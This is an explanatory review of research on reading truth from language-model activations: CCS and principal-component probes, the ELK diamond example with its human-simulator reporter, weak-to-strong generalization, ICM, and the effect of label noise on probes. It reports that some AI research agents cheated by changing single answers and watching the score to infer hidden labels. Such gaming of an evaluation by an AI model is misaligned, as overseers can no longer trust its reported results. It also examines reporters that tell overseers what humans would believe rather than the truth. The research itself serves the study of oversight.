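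One could object that instructions to avoid myths should help because they are relevant to the task. Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral 7B with a different set of true and false claims. Accuracy for the top principal component rose from 66 per cent with the plain prompt to 79 per cent with either alternative, while a probe trained on correct labels scored 81 per cent with all three. So truth was about as linearly readable under the plain prompt, but the unlabelled method was worse at finding it. This is some of the best evidence that unlabelled search finds the most prominent feature, because people could easily choose any of these prompts in practice.

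Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the top principal component agreed on more answers than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. They take this as a sign that the logical constraints do little. But two quite different methods would also agree more often than chance if some questions were harder than others, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Their interpretation does fit the finding that the top principal component is almost as accurate as CCS.

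### The human simulator

Alice is invented, but the opinions of real labellers pose a similar problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. Suppose a plan would replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict the video correctly, the system may have to represent the swap, but people watching the video would think the diamond was safe.

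The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases in which people can tell what happened, and hope that it will also answer correctly when people can't. The reporter could become what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which translates what the system represents about the diamond into an answer. Or it could become a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two give identical answers in the simple cases and so have identical losses, but only the direct translator would report the fake.

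Predictable human mistakes in the labels make matters worse, as with the code reviewers. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong in this way, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 950. Random mistakes wouldn't favour either, since neither could predict them.

Better-informed labels only partly solve the problem. The developers could ask someone to tamper with the camera and then label the result. Those labels would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but a reporter that simulates someone who checks for every known trick would still match them. That reporter would give wrong answers only when the AI system used a trick that nobody understands.

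Even without labels, CCS can find a feature for what people would say instead of one for what is true. Someone who would say "Yes" to "Is the diamond in the room?" would normally say that "No" is the wrong answer, so a feature for what people would say can satisfy the CCS losses as well as a feature for truth does. The same threat applies to fine-tuned models and supervised probes.

A linear probe may have an advantage because it is too simple to simulate a person by itself. It can act as a human simulator only if the model already represents what people would say. But language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, so they probably do represent this. Farquhar and colleagues expect them to have features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people.

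It is uncertain how likely a human simulator is. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case, and they say it is not obvious which kind of reporter gradient descent would find. The Alice experiments don't settle this, because the probes may only have been matching words. Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that an unlabelled method doesn't have to end up with human opinion. They tested their label-free method on guessing the gender of a blog's author, a task at which pretrained models are much better than people, and it drew out more of that ability than prompting with weak human labels did. But bloggers often reveal their gender in the text, so a model can learn the right answers during training, which it can't do for a question nobody has ever answered.

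Researchers are still working on this problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes it in the same terms and proposes training a model under supervision of varying quality, in the hope that it will generalize to an ideal evaluator.

### Adding constraints beyond negation

If negation is too weak a test, researchers could add others, such as requiring that "A and B" never be more probable than A. Farquhar and colleagues expect extra constraints to eliminate trivial features such as the random words. But the beliefs of a sensible character would pass most such tests, so they are unlikely to separate truth from what a well-informed person would say.

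Christiano and colleagues describe a more promising test, which compares a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose an obscure step in a burglary creates a 49 per cent chance that someone tampers with the camera, and people don't know about the connection. Independently, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the burglar. A direct translator would report both tampering and a safe diamond in about 0.5 per cent of cases (0.49 × 0.01), as independence implies.

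A human simulator would base its answers on the video, which shows a diamond about half the time. When it does, people who think tampering and a successful defence are equally rare would consider each explanation about equally likely. The simulator would report tampering in about 25 per cent of cases and a safe diamond in about 25 per cent. If these reports were independent, both would occur in about 6 per cent of cases, but the simulator would report both in only about 0.5 per cent. This strange negative correlation makes it possible to identify the simulator without knowing what happened to the diamond.

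Christiano and colleagues worry that a sophisticated reporter could adjust its answers to hide such patterns, though they call their argument "very far from watertight". A linear probe couldn't do this by itself, so the test may suit probes better than more powerful reporters. But the test is a thought experiment with known probabilities. On real questions, people would have to decide which correlations are suspicious.

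### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito and colleagues try to remove prominent irrelevant features before the search. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels anything that takes opposite values within the pair, including truth. They then group similar averages into clusters and normalize the activations of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster.

In the random-word example, only the word remains after averaging, so the pairs form a "Banana" cluster and a "Shed" cluster. Within the "Banana" cluster, every "positive" text scores +1 on label × word. Subtracting the cluster's average reduces this score to zero, which removes the distraction. Truth remains as long as each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews. The table shows accuracy on Mistral 7B, in per cent, before and after this change.

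| Distraction | Method | Standard normalization | Within clusters | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Top principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

These are large improvements in three of the four cases, and nobody had to identify the distraction in advance. However, the method works only if the averages contain no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, the "positive" texts in each cluster would be all true or all false, and subtracting the average would also remove the information about truth.

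For the same reason, clustering is poorly suited to removing human opinion. Suppose people are right about 95 per cent of questions, and the clusters separate the questions they would answer "Yes" from those they would answer "No". Normalizing would remove the feature for human opinion, but also about four fifths of the variance in truth. The rest would come mostly from the questions people get wrong, which is the information we want, but the search would have to find it among many other weak features. Clustering also didn't help with the wording of the prompt. The top principal component scored 66, 79 and 79 per cent on the three prompts with or without it.

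### A few labels to choose among directions

Another reply is to accept that many features satisfy the constraints and use further evidence to choose among them. This builds on a hope that Burns set out in a 2022 post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, that a model has only a few truth-like features to check. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few, because a model can represent the beliefs of many different people.

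A long list is not a serious problem if the candidates are unrelated to truth. Suppose a search produces 1,000 such directions, each with an even chance of matching any given label. The expected number that match 20 correct labels by luck is 1,000 / 2²⁰, or about 0.001. A small set of reliable labels would therefore quickly eliminate the random words and Alice's random opinions. Choosing among existing directions also needs far fewer labels than training a probe with thousands of parameters.

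The labels do not help rule out a direction for human opinion, because it will match every label that people get right, whether there are 20 labels or 20,000. The search may also fail to include a good truth direction among its candidates. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used labelled easy questions to weight candidate directions and found that this only partly overcame more prominent features.

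Labelled questions about known misconceptions would rule out a direction for popular opinion, since most people get them wrong. But a direction for expert opinion would still match every label, because experts know the right answers.

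## The case for fine-tuning on weak labels

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that wrong labels may do less damage than we would expect, because a capable model doesn't need its supervisor to teach it the task. For example, a model that can write complicated code should already represent whether the code does what the user asked. The labels only have to indicate which of the model's many representations people want, and labels with some mistakes may be enough for that.

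But fine-tuning also rewards the model for matching mistakes in the labels. The model could instead learn to predict what its supervisor would answer, like the human simulator in the diamond example. The outcome depends on the task, the amount of training and the kind of mistake.

### Small supervisors and large students

The experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. The compute used to train them varied by a factor of up to ten million. In each experiment, a small model supplied the labels and a larger one, the student, learned from them.

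On 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 20 per cent even with the weakest supervisors. For the largest students it was often above 50 per cent. On chess puzzles, where the task was to find the best move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40 per cent for some pairs of supervisor and student that were similar in size. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less on chess.

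The worst results came from reward modelling, the task of predicting which of several chatbot replies a person will prefer. PGR was usually about 10 per cent and almost never above 20. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, so this task is closer to real supervision than the language datasets are.

Low salience may be part of the problem. When the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the replies, without showing it which ones people preferred, PGR on reward modelling rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. This extra training may have made the quality of a reply more prominent in the student's activations. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the student may also have learned from their content.

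### A loss that lets the student disagree

Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language datasets by changing the training target. Plain fine-tuning moves the student's prediction towards the supervisor's. Their confidence loss moves it towards a mixture of the supervisor's prediction and the student's own answer:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's answer

The weak label is the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes", and the student's answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose a snippet is unsafe, but the supervisor gives this a probability of only 0.3, while the student gives it 0.8. With plain fine-tuning, the target is 0.3, so training pushes the student towards the wrong answer. With α = 0.75, the highest value the researchers used, the target is:

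0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825

The student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student has some time to learn the task from the labels before its own answers have much influence on training.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language datasets from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and it didn't help much when the two models were close in size. This makes sense because the loss reinforces the student's answers whether they are right or wrong, so it can only help if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor.

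The method also relies on balanced data, a weakness it shares with contrast-consistent search (CCS). The researchers chose the cut-off for rounding so that exactly half the examples in each batch counted as "yes". A team looking for rare flaws in code would have to estimate the share of flawed examples from the weak labels, and that estimate will be too low if reviewers miss most of the flaws. Confidence losses gave poor results in the researchers' tests on highly unbalanced data.

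### Copied errors

Students trained with ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels did copy their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training data. The student was learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new questions. Memorizing individual examples can't explain the drop, because the student hadn't yet seen any of them twice.

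To measure how much imitating the supervisor hurts the student, Burns and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on true labels was highest. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling. On the language datasets, it raised PGR by 15 points over training to the end, and by 10 over stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. Nobody could do this without true labels, but it shows that imitation accounts for a substantial part of the lost performance. The confidence loss reduced the problem. For the widest gaps between student and supervisor, it cut the advantage of stopping by true labels rather than weak ones from about 15 points to 5.

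The researchers also measured how often the student and its supervisor gave the same answer. If a supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time, a perfect student would agree with it on 70 per cent of questions. A student that repeated 95 per cent of the supervisor's right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones would agree with it on 84.5 per cent of questions but be right on only 78.5 per cent. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is a sign of copying.

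Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even though they have more capacity to fit them. This encouraging result may not hold for human supervisors. Training on human writing is likely to teach a model how people make mistakes, but nothing in particular would have taught the GPT-4 models how a small language model does. Burns and colleagues consider this one of the two main ways their setup may be too optimistic. The other is that the training text probably contained questions similar to those in the tests, along with good human answers.

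They tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, much as Farquhar and colleagues did with Alice's. The model could then copy the supervisor just by reading the prompt. Average PGR dropped from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent with plain fine-tuning, and from about 80 per cent to 4.6 per cent with the confidence loss. So the impressive results depend on the supervisor's errors being hard to predict.

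Other tests kept the number of wrong labels fixed and changed only which examples had them. Students often improved throughout training when the errors were on random examples. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster than they learned a small model's errors.

The clearest of these tests used linear probes on a dataset of science questions. The supervisor was a probe that could use only some of the entries in each activation. The student was a probe that could use all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. To combine both kinds of error, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 entries.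 The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it did about as well as that supervisor had done before they added the noise.

### Theories of when a student drops errors

There is a geometric explanation for this result, which Charikar and colleagues worked out for students that train only a final linear layer on top of a fixed model. Such a student is essentially a probe. If training minimizes squared error on unlimited data, and some probe gives the true answers, then:

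student's error = supervisor's error − misfit

Here the errors are mean squared distances from the truth, and the misfit is the mean squared distance between the student's answers and the weak labels. We can think of each possible set of answers as a point in space. The sets that a probe can produce form a flat surface, and the truth is on it. The weak labels are usually off the surface, and training finds the point on the surface closest to them. The line from the labels to that point meets the surface at a right angle, so the formula follows from Pythagoras' theorem. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is 0.08.

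The student drops exactly the errors that it can't express. In the science experiment, it could express all the supervisor's answers, so the misfit was close to zero and there was nothing to gain. Random errors don't follow any feature of the activations, so with enough data almost all of them become part of the misfit. With too little data, a probe with thousands of weights can fit even the random errors, and the benefit disappears. Missed range checks are harder to remove, because a capable model may well represent whether code checks the range of a quantity. A probe could then learn to make the same exception as the reviewers.

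A fine-tuned model can express nearly anything, so its success needs another explanation. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) draws on a theory by Lang and colleagues, in which a student can correct its supervisor if it gives similar examples similar answers. If a mislabelled snippet resembles many correctly labelled ones, the student can't easily fit the wrong label without getting the others wrong. The student can also extend its answers to examples the supervisor was unsure about. The theory suggests errors are most harmful when they cluster. If reviewers pass nearly every snippet with an unchecked quantity, the snippets most similar to a mislabelled one are mislabelled too.

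*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a simplified task that requires both an easy, specialized skill and a hard, general one. The supervisor can learn only the easy skill. The student already has the hard skill from earlier training and learns the easy one from the supervisor's imperfect labels, so it outperforms the supervisor. But too much training on those labels can make it forget the hard skill. This may partly explain why accuracy on true labels rose and then fell in the OpenAI experiments.

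More weak labels could therefore make the model worse. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports on student models trained on 8 billion to 512 billion tokens of another language model's outputs. Students larger than their teachers outperformed them only when the data was limited. With enough data, they got worse until they matched their teachers. The proposed explanation is that a larger student can represent any function the teacher computes, so it will learn that function if it sees enough examples. A team that collects more labels to average out reviewers' random mistakes may also be training the model to copy their systematic mistakes more closely.

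### Probes and fine-tuning on the same weak labels

If finding directions is more robust to bad labels than fine-tuning is, switching from true labels to weak ones should lower a probe's accuracy less than a fine-tuned model's. Burns and colleagues trained probes and fine-tuned models on both kinds of label, using some of the language datasets. They also fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on true ones.

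| Method | Labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | true | 72% |
| Probe | weak | below 72% |
| Fine-tuning | true | 82% |
| Fine-tuning | weak | noticeably below 78% |
| Fine-tuning, then a probe | weak, then true | 78% |

The two weak-label results appear only as bars on a chart, without figures. The text describes each as worse than the same method with true labels, and fine-tuning on weak labels as noticeably worse than the 78 per cent from the combined method. So weak labels lowered the fine-tuned model's score by more than four points. The probe's score could have fallen by less or more than that, so the stated results don't show that probes are more resistant to weak labels. A probe would also need to be considerably more resistant to be the better choice, since it scores ten points lower than fine-tuning when the labels are correct.

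In an appendix, the researchers repeated the main experiment with probes instead of fine-tuning, across a range of model sizes. They found a similar pattern, and say that fine-tuning gives better results, although probes are much quicker to train. If probes had a large advantage on weak labels, we would expect to see it here.

A test on images shows that probes can learn from a weak supervisor but are less accurate than probes trained on true labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with an accuracy of 56.6 per cent. The student was a probe on a stronger model that had learned from images without any labels. The probe reached 64.2 per cent with AlexNet's labels, more than ten points below the 74.9 per cent it reached with true labels. Training on the weak labels closed about 40 per cent of the gap between AlexNet and the probe trained on true labels, without any change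 to the underlying model.

Training fewer parameters doesn't seem to protect much either. Burns and colleagues tried LoRA, which limits fine-tuning to a compact correction, and found no improvement at any size they tried. Stronger penalties on large weights didn't help significantly.

These results apply to probes trained on the labels by gradient descent. The language experiments also used activations from the final layer, where probes often do worse than in the middle layers. None of the tests used a difference of means, which could be more resistant to label errors because it cannot fit individual labels in the same way.

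The most useful finding may be that fine-tuning on weak labels made the right answers easier to read from the activations, even though the model's outputs copied some of the supervisor's errors. After this fine-tuning, a probe trained on true labels improved from 72 to 78 per cent, closing 60 per cent of the gap to fine-tuning on true labels. Kirichenko and colleagues saw something similar in models trained on misleading cues, whose outputs were very biased while their activations still represented the intended concept well. This suggests fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept more prominent, then using a probe to read it. But the probe that reached 78 per cent needed true labels, and one trained on the original weak labels might relearn the supervisor's errors.

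### Results on newer models

The basic effect also appears in more recent models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. The larger model consistently outperformed its supervisor on 21 language datasets. The group also tried several probe-based methods and changes to the loss function, but only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently.

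Judging chatbot replies remains difficult for the standard methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used the same small Qwen model to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 23 per cent. The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared their findings and submitted predictions to a server that returned the PGR. After five days, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents found a method with a PGR of 97 per cent.

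One of the agents' other methods, with a PGR of 78 per cent, deals directly with errors that depend on the example. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong in each case, based on features such as the supervisor's confidence and how steady the strong model's own preference is when the prompt changes. It then combines the weak label with the strong model's view using Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives a probability of 0.8 that reply A is better, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor chooses B in 40 per cent of similar cases where A is better, and in 70 per cent of those where B is better, the probability that A is better becomes:

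(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.32 / 0.46 = 0.70

The new label favours A, even though the supervisor did not. The method fine-tunes the student on these corrected labels, uses the student's predictions to improve the estimates, and repeats.

These scores are far higher than any from 2023 on reward modelling, but there are reasons to be cautious. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so the test data guided their search. Some also cheated, for example by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to work out the true label. The best method also worked for judging maths and code, which is reassuring, but another that the researchers tried worked on maths but not on code.

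The researchers also tried the Bayesian method with Claude Sonnet 4 on production data about helpfulness, but the improvement of 0.5 points was within the noise. They found that the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would have helped.

Since 2023 it has become clear that far more of the gap can be recovered, at least when true labels are available to score each attempt. A team supervising a model on questions nobody can answer couldn't score its attempts this way, so it would have to choose a method that worked elsewhere and hope that it transferred.

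### Fine-tuning on the model's own labels

A strong model may not need a supervisor if it already represents the task. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method from Wen and colleagues, is based on this idea. It searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them.

They illustrate it with four claims. One is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another is the reverse. The other two make the same comparison between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. A claim and its reverse can't both be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Given an example that marks "honesty is more harmless" as true, the model predicts that "writing correct code is more harmless" is also true, so a set that marks both as true scores highly.

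A set that marks both as false would also be coherent, but the model has learned what "harmless" and "true" mean and assigns that set a lower probability. CCS lacks this information, so someone has to specify which end of a direction means "true". ICM is also fairly robust at identifying which label means "true". On TruthfulQA, its accuracy fell only moderately when the search started from labels that were all wrong.

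Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on these labels and compared them with models fine-tuned on labels from other sources. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the result for true labels unless otherwise noted.

| Task | CCS probe | Labels from GPT-4o | Model's own labels (ICM) | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging maths solutions | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
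| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowdworkers' labels) |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | not tested | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 |

The researchers gave CCS an advantage by using the true answers to choose its best layer and the better end of its direction. ICM still beat it by 10 to 28 points. On the first two tasks and the last, ICM came within about a point of training on true labels.

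To test whether these models simply tolerate wrong labels, Wen and colleagues added random errors to true labels until the labels were exactly as accurate as ICM's. When they put examples with each set of labels in the model's prompt, ICM's labels worked substantially better. This is surprising, since random errors did the least harm in the OpenAI experiments. The likely reason is that ICM's errors fit how the model already interprets the task, so they don't obscure which concept the labels represent. But that also means the model has little basis for correcting them.

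Some of ICM's success may come from simply showing the model what kind of answer to give. Base models often do badly without examples because they don't know this, so low starting scores can make any method look impressive. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53 to 93 per cent of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correct ones. When the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned models on labels the models had produced, some runs fell to 50 to 55 per cent accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Their simple methods also gained nothing from larger training sets. They did not test whether ICM has the same problem.

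Good human labels can still work better than ICM. With 5,000 pairs of replies, a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet did worse on average when trained with ICM than with production-quality human labels. On two difficult test sets, the version trained on human labels reached 66 per cent accuracy, while most of the other reward models scored close to chance. But a reward model trained with ICM on all 5,000 pairs did better than one trained on human labels for only 512 of them, so ICM could be useful where good labels are scarce.

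ICM also failed to discover the researchers' secret preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the task pointed to that rule. A model could have learned the preference from enough flawed labels, for example if a supervisor preferred the sun poem 80 per cent of the time. Weak labels therefore provide information about what people want, which a model cannot get from internal consistency.

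### Labels and gradients are separate choices

Whether to use outside labels and whether to fine-tune the model are separate choices. CCS uses no labels and leaves the model's weights unchanged, while ICM also does without outside labels but fine-tunes the model.

| | Weights stay fixed | Weights change |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels from a supervisor** | Trained probe, difference of means | Fine-tuning on weak labels |
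| **No outside labels** | CCS, top principal component | ICM |

A model trained on a supervisor's labels can learn the supervisor's errors, while an unsupervised method may pick up whatever concept is most prominent, even if it doesn't use directions. Canavan and colleagues tested a method related to ICM that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly labels examples and uses those labels in its next prompt. They ran it on political statements that had separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when prompted about accuracy, the model gave answers that matched political leaning better. CCS also matched political leaning better. They didn't test fine-tuning, but ICM's dependence on concepts the model already associates with the task suggests a similar risk.

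A method can also combine elements from different parts of the table. One of the AI agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 93 per cent on chatbot replies, uses a direction to decide which weak labels to trust. It trains a CCS probe on the strong model's activations and uses the weak labels to determine which end means "better". It then fine-tunes the model, giving more weight to examples on which the probe and the supervisor agree and very little to the rest. Finally, it tries small random changes to the model's weights and repeatedly adjusts them in ways that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the two replies swap places.

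This method worked well when the supervisor was a small language model, and there was no particular reason to expect the probe to make the same errors. With human supervisors, the most prominent direction might represent what people would say. The probe would then reproduce people's mistakes, and the method would give the mistaken labels extra weight.

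## Which labelling errors cancel in an average and which do not

A difference of means uses a label only to decide whether an example's activation goes into the positive average or the negative one, so we can calculate how wrong labels change the direction. Random errors make the direction shorter, but it still points the same way. If annotators make mistakes because they respond to some other feature of the text, the direction turns towards that feature, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't correct this.

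### Random errors shorten the direction

Let μ₁ be the average activation of true statements and μ₀ that of false ones. With correct labels, the difference of means is μ₁ − μ₀. Now suppose that a share α of the statements labelled true are false, and a share β of those labelled false are true. If the errors are random, the false statements in the "true" group are a random sample of all false statements, so they still average μ₀. For the same reason, the true statements in the "false" group average μ₁. Each group's average is therefore a mixture:

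mean(labelled true) = (1 − α) μ₁ + α μ₀

mean(labelled false) = β μ₁ + (1 − β) μ₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

difference of means = (1 − α − β) (μ₁ − μ₀)

Suppose unsafe snippets average (4, 1) and safe ones average (1, 1), so the difference with correct labels is (3, 0). If 10 per cent of the snippets labelled unsafe are safe, and 30 per cent of those labelled safe are unsafe, the two groups average (3.7, 1) and (1.9, 1). The difference is then (1.8, 0), which has the same direction but 0.6 times the length. If the two error rates add up to 1, both groups contain the same proportion of unsafe snippets and the difference is zero. If they add up to more than 1, the difference points in the opposite direction.

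*Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) describes this kind of mixing as a common model of label noise. The shares α and β differ from annotators' error rates, and the gap can be large when one class is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 snippets are unsafe and reviewers mislabel a random 5 per cent. They label 19 of the unsafe snippets correctly, but they also label 49 safe ones as unsafe. So 49 of the 68 snippets labelled unsafe are safe, α is 0.72, and the direction keeps only 28 per cent of its length.

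A shorter vector ranks examples in the same order, so its AUROC doesn't change. A threshold is less reliable. If the team puts it halfway between the averages of the two labelled groups, it will be only 14 per cent of the way from the true safe average to the true unsafe one, and the probe will flag many safe snippets. For steering, a shorter vector has a weaker effect unless the team increases the multiplier. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* that swapping labels mostly shortened the steering vector, while adding examples of a different behaviour changed its direction.

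Random errors also make a good probe look worse than it is when the team tests it on the same kind of labels. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that:

measured AUROC = (1 − α − β) × true AUROC + (α + β) / 2

If α and β add up to 0.4, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.9 will appear to have an AUROC of 0.74. But the formula preserves the order of any two probes, so a team can use noisy labels to choose the better one without knowing how many labels are wrong. The order is not guaranteed to hold for ordinary accuracy, or for AUROC when the errors are systematic.

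### How many more labels random errors require

The shorter direction would do no harm if the team had unlimited data. With limited data, each average is slightly off by chance, and this chance error stays about the same size while the difference between the groups shrinks. With balanced classes and a share ρ of labels flipped at random, α and β both equal ρ, so the difference shrinks to 1 − 2ρ times its clean length. Chance error in an average falls with the square root of the number of examples. To find the direction as accurately as with clean labels, the team therefore needs about this many times as many labels:

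1 / (1 − 2ρ)²

The table shows this effect at different error rates. The last column gives the typical angle between the estimated direction and the correct one in an invented example with 1,000 labels. In this example, the two class averages are 4 units apart, and activations also vary along 100 other directions with a standard deviation of 1 unit in each.

| Labels flipped | Length of direction | Labels needed | Typical angle with 1,000 labels |
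|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1× | 9° |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6× | 11° |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8× | 15° |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3× | 22° |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25× | 38° |

A team can tolerate random errors of 10 or 20 per cent, because the 2,800 cheap labels needed to match 1,000 careful ones will often cost less. The number of labels needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches 50 per cent.

Other methods need a similar increase in labels to make up for noise. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, compare a classifier trained on noisy labels with the best possible classifier. In the worst case, its extra errors are at least proportional to (1/κ)√(1/n), where n is the number of labels and κ is 1 − 2ρ for random flips. Keeping this bound the same as with clean labels again requires 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels. They also prove that one can come close to this limit by ignoring the noise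 and choosing the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the noisy labels.

### A systematic error that turns the direction

Suppose the truth of a statement, t, is +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. Its persuasiveness, s, is also +1 or −1 and has nothing to do with its truth, so all four combinations are equally common. The model's activation has two entries, (t, 3s), which makes persuasiveness the more prominent feature. Annotators usually label statements by truth, but on a random fifth of them they go by persuasiveness instead. Half of those labels are right anyway, so 90 per cent of all labels are right. With 1,000 statements, the labels are:

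| Statement | Activation | Labelled true | Labelled false |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and persuasive | (1, 3) | 250 | 0 |
| True but unpersuasive | (1, −3) | 200 | 50 |
| False but persuasive | (−1, 3) | 50 | 200 |
| False and unpersuasive | (−1, −3) | 0 | 250 |

Among the 500 statements labelled true, the two entries average:

first entry = (250 + 200 − 50) / 500 = 0.8

second entry = 3 × (250 − 200 + 50) / 500 = 0.6

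By symmetry, the statements labelled false average (−0.8, −0.6). The difference of means is (1.6, 1.2), which points the same way as (0.8, 0.6). Correct labels would have given (2, 0), so the errors rotate the direction by 37 degrees.

That may not seem like much, but the score of a statement is now:

0.8 × t + 0.6 × 3s = 0.8t + 1.8s

Persuasiveness always outweighs truth in the probe's score, so the probe classifies every persuasive statement as true and every unpersuasive one as false. It is right half the time, even though 90 per cent of its training labels were right, and it matches only 60 per cent of those labels. Its AUROC is 0.75, because truth still affects the ranking among equally persuasive statements.

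The damage is so large because the size of the second entry counts twice, once when the team averages the activations and again when it scores a statement. If the activation is (t, ks) and annotators follow s on a share q of statements, the score is proportional to:

(1 − q) t + k² q s

The probe follows persuasiveness once k²q is greater than 1 − q. With k = 3, this happens when annotators follow persuasiveness on more than a tenth of statements, a threshold at which only 5 per cent of the labels are wrong. If the two features were equally prominent, it would take more than half. So a difference of means, like unlabelled search, can pick out a prominent feature instead of truth. Labels make this less likely, but a few biased ones are enough to cause it if the other feature is prominent enough.

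### Least squares on the same labels

Least squares uses the same activations and labels but chooses weights that minimize the average squared gap between the score and the label, with "true" counted as +1 and "false" as −1. Because t and s are independent, we can calculate each weight separately, by averaging the label times the entry and dividing by the average of the entry squared:

weight on first entry = 0.8 / 1 = 0.8

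weight on second entry = 0.6 / 9 = 0.067

The score is 0.8t + 0.067 × 3s = 0.8t + 0.2s. Truth now has more weight than persuasiveness, so the probe classifies every statement correctly, including the 10% that annotators mislabelled. Dividing by the squared size of each entry removed the advantage persuasiveness had from being more prominent.

The labels therefore contained enough information. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version of this. The chance of a wrong label can vary from item to item, but if it is always below one half and doesn't depend on the true answer for that item, the classifier that best predicts the noisy labels also best predicts the true ones. In the example, the chance is zero when truth and persuasiveness agree and 20 per cent when they disagree. The theorem assumes that the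 method can choose any classifier, so it may not hold for a restricted set such as linear probes. Least squares happens to find the right answer here, but the difference of means does not.

If annotators label by persuasiveness instead of truth on a share q of statements, the least-squares score is (1 − q)t + qs, where t is truth and s is persuasiveness. When q is 60 per cent, the score is 0.4t + 0.6s, so the probe classifies by persuasiveness and is right half the time. The labels are 70 per cent right overall, but they are wrong on 60 per cent of the statements where truth and persuasiveness disagree. Collecting more labels this way would only make the estimate of the same wrong rule more precise.

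Zhu and colleagues measure this with what they call relative signal strength. For a yes-or-no label, it is:

(chance of the label "true" − ½) / (chance that the item is true − ½)

For a true statement, the signal strength is the share of annotators' labels that say "true", minus 0.5, divided by 0.5, or zero if the result is negative. If annotators label the statement true 80 per cent of the time, its signal strength is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Where the signal strength is zero, errors remain however much data there is. If such items make up a share ε of a yes-or-no task, no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee an extra error rate below ε/2 without further assumptions.

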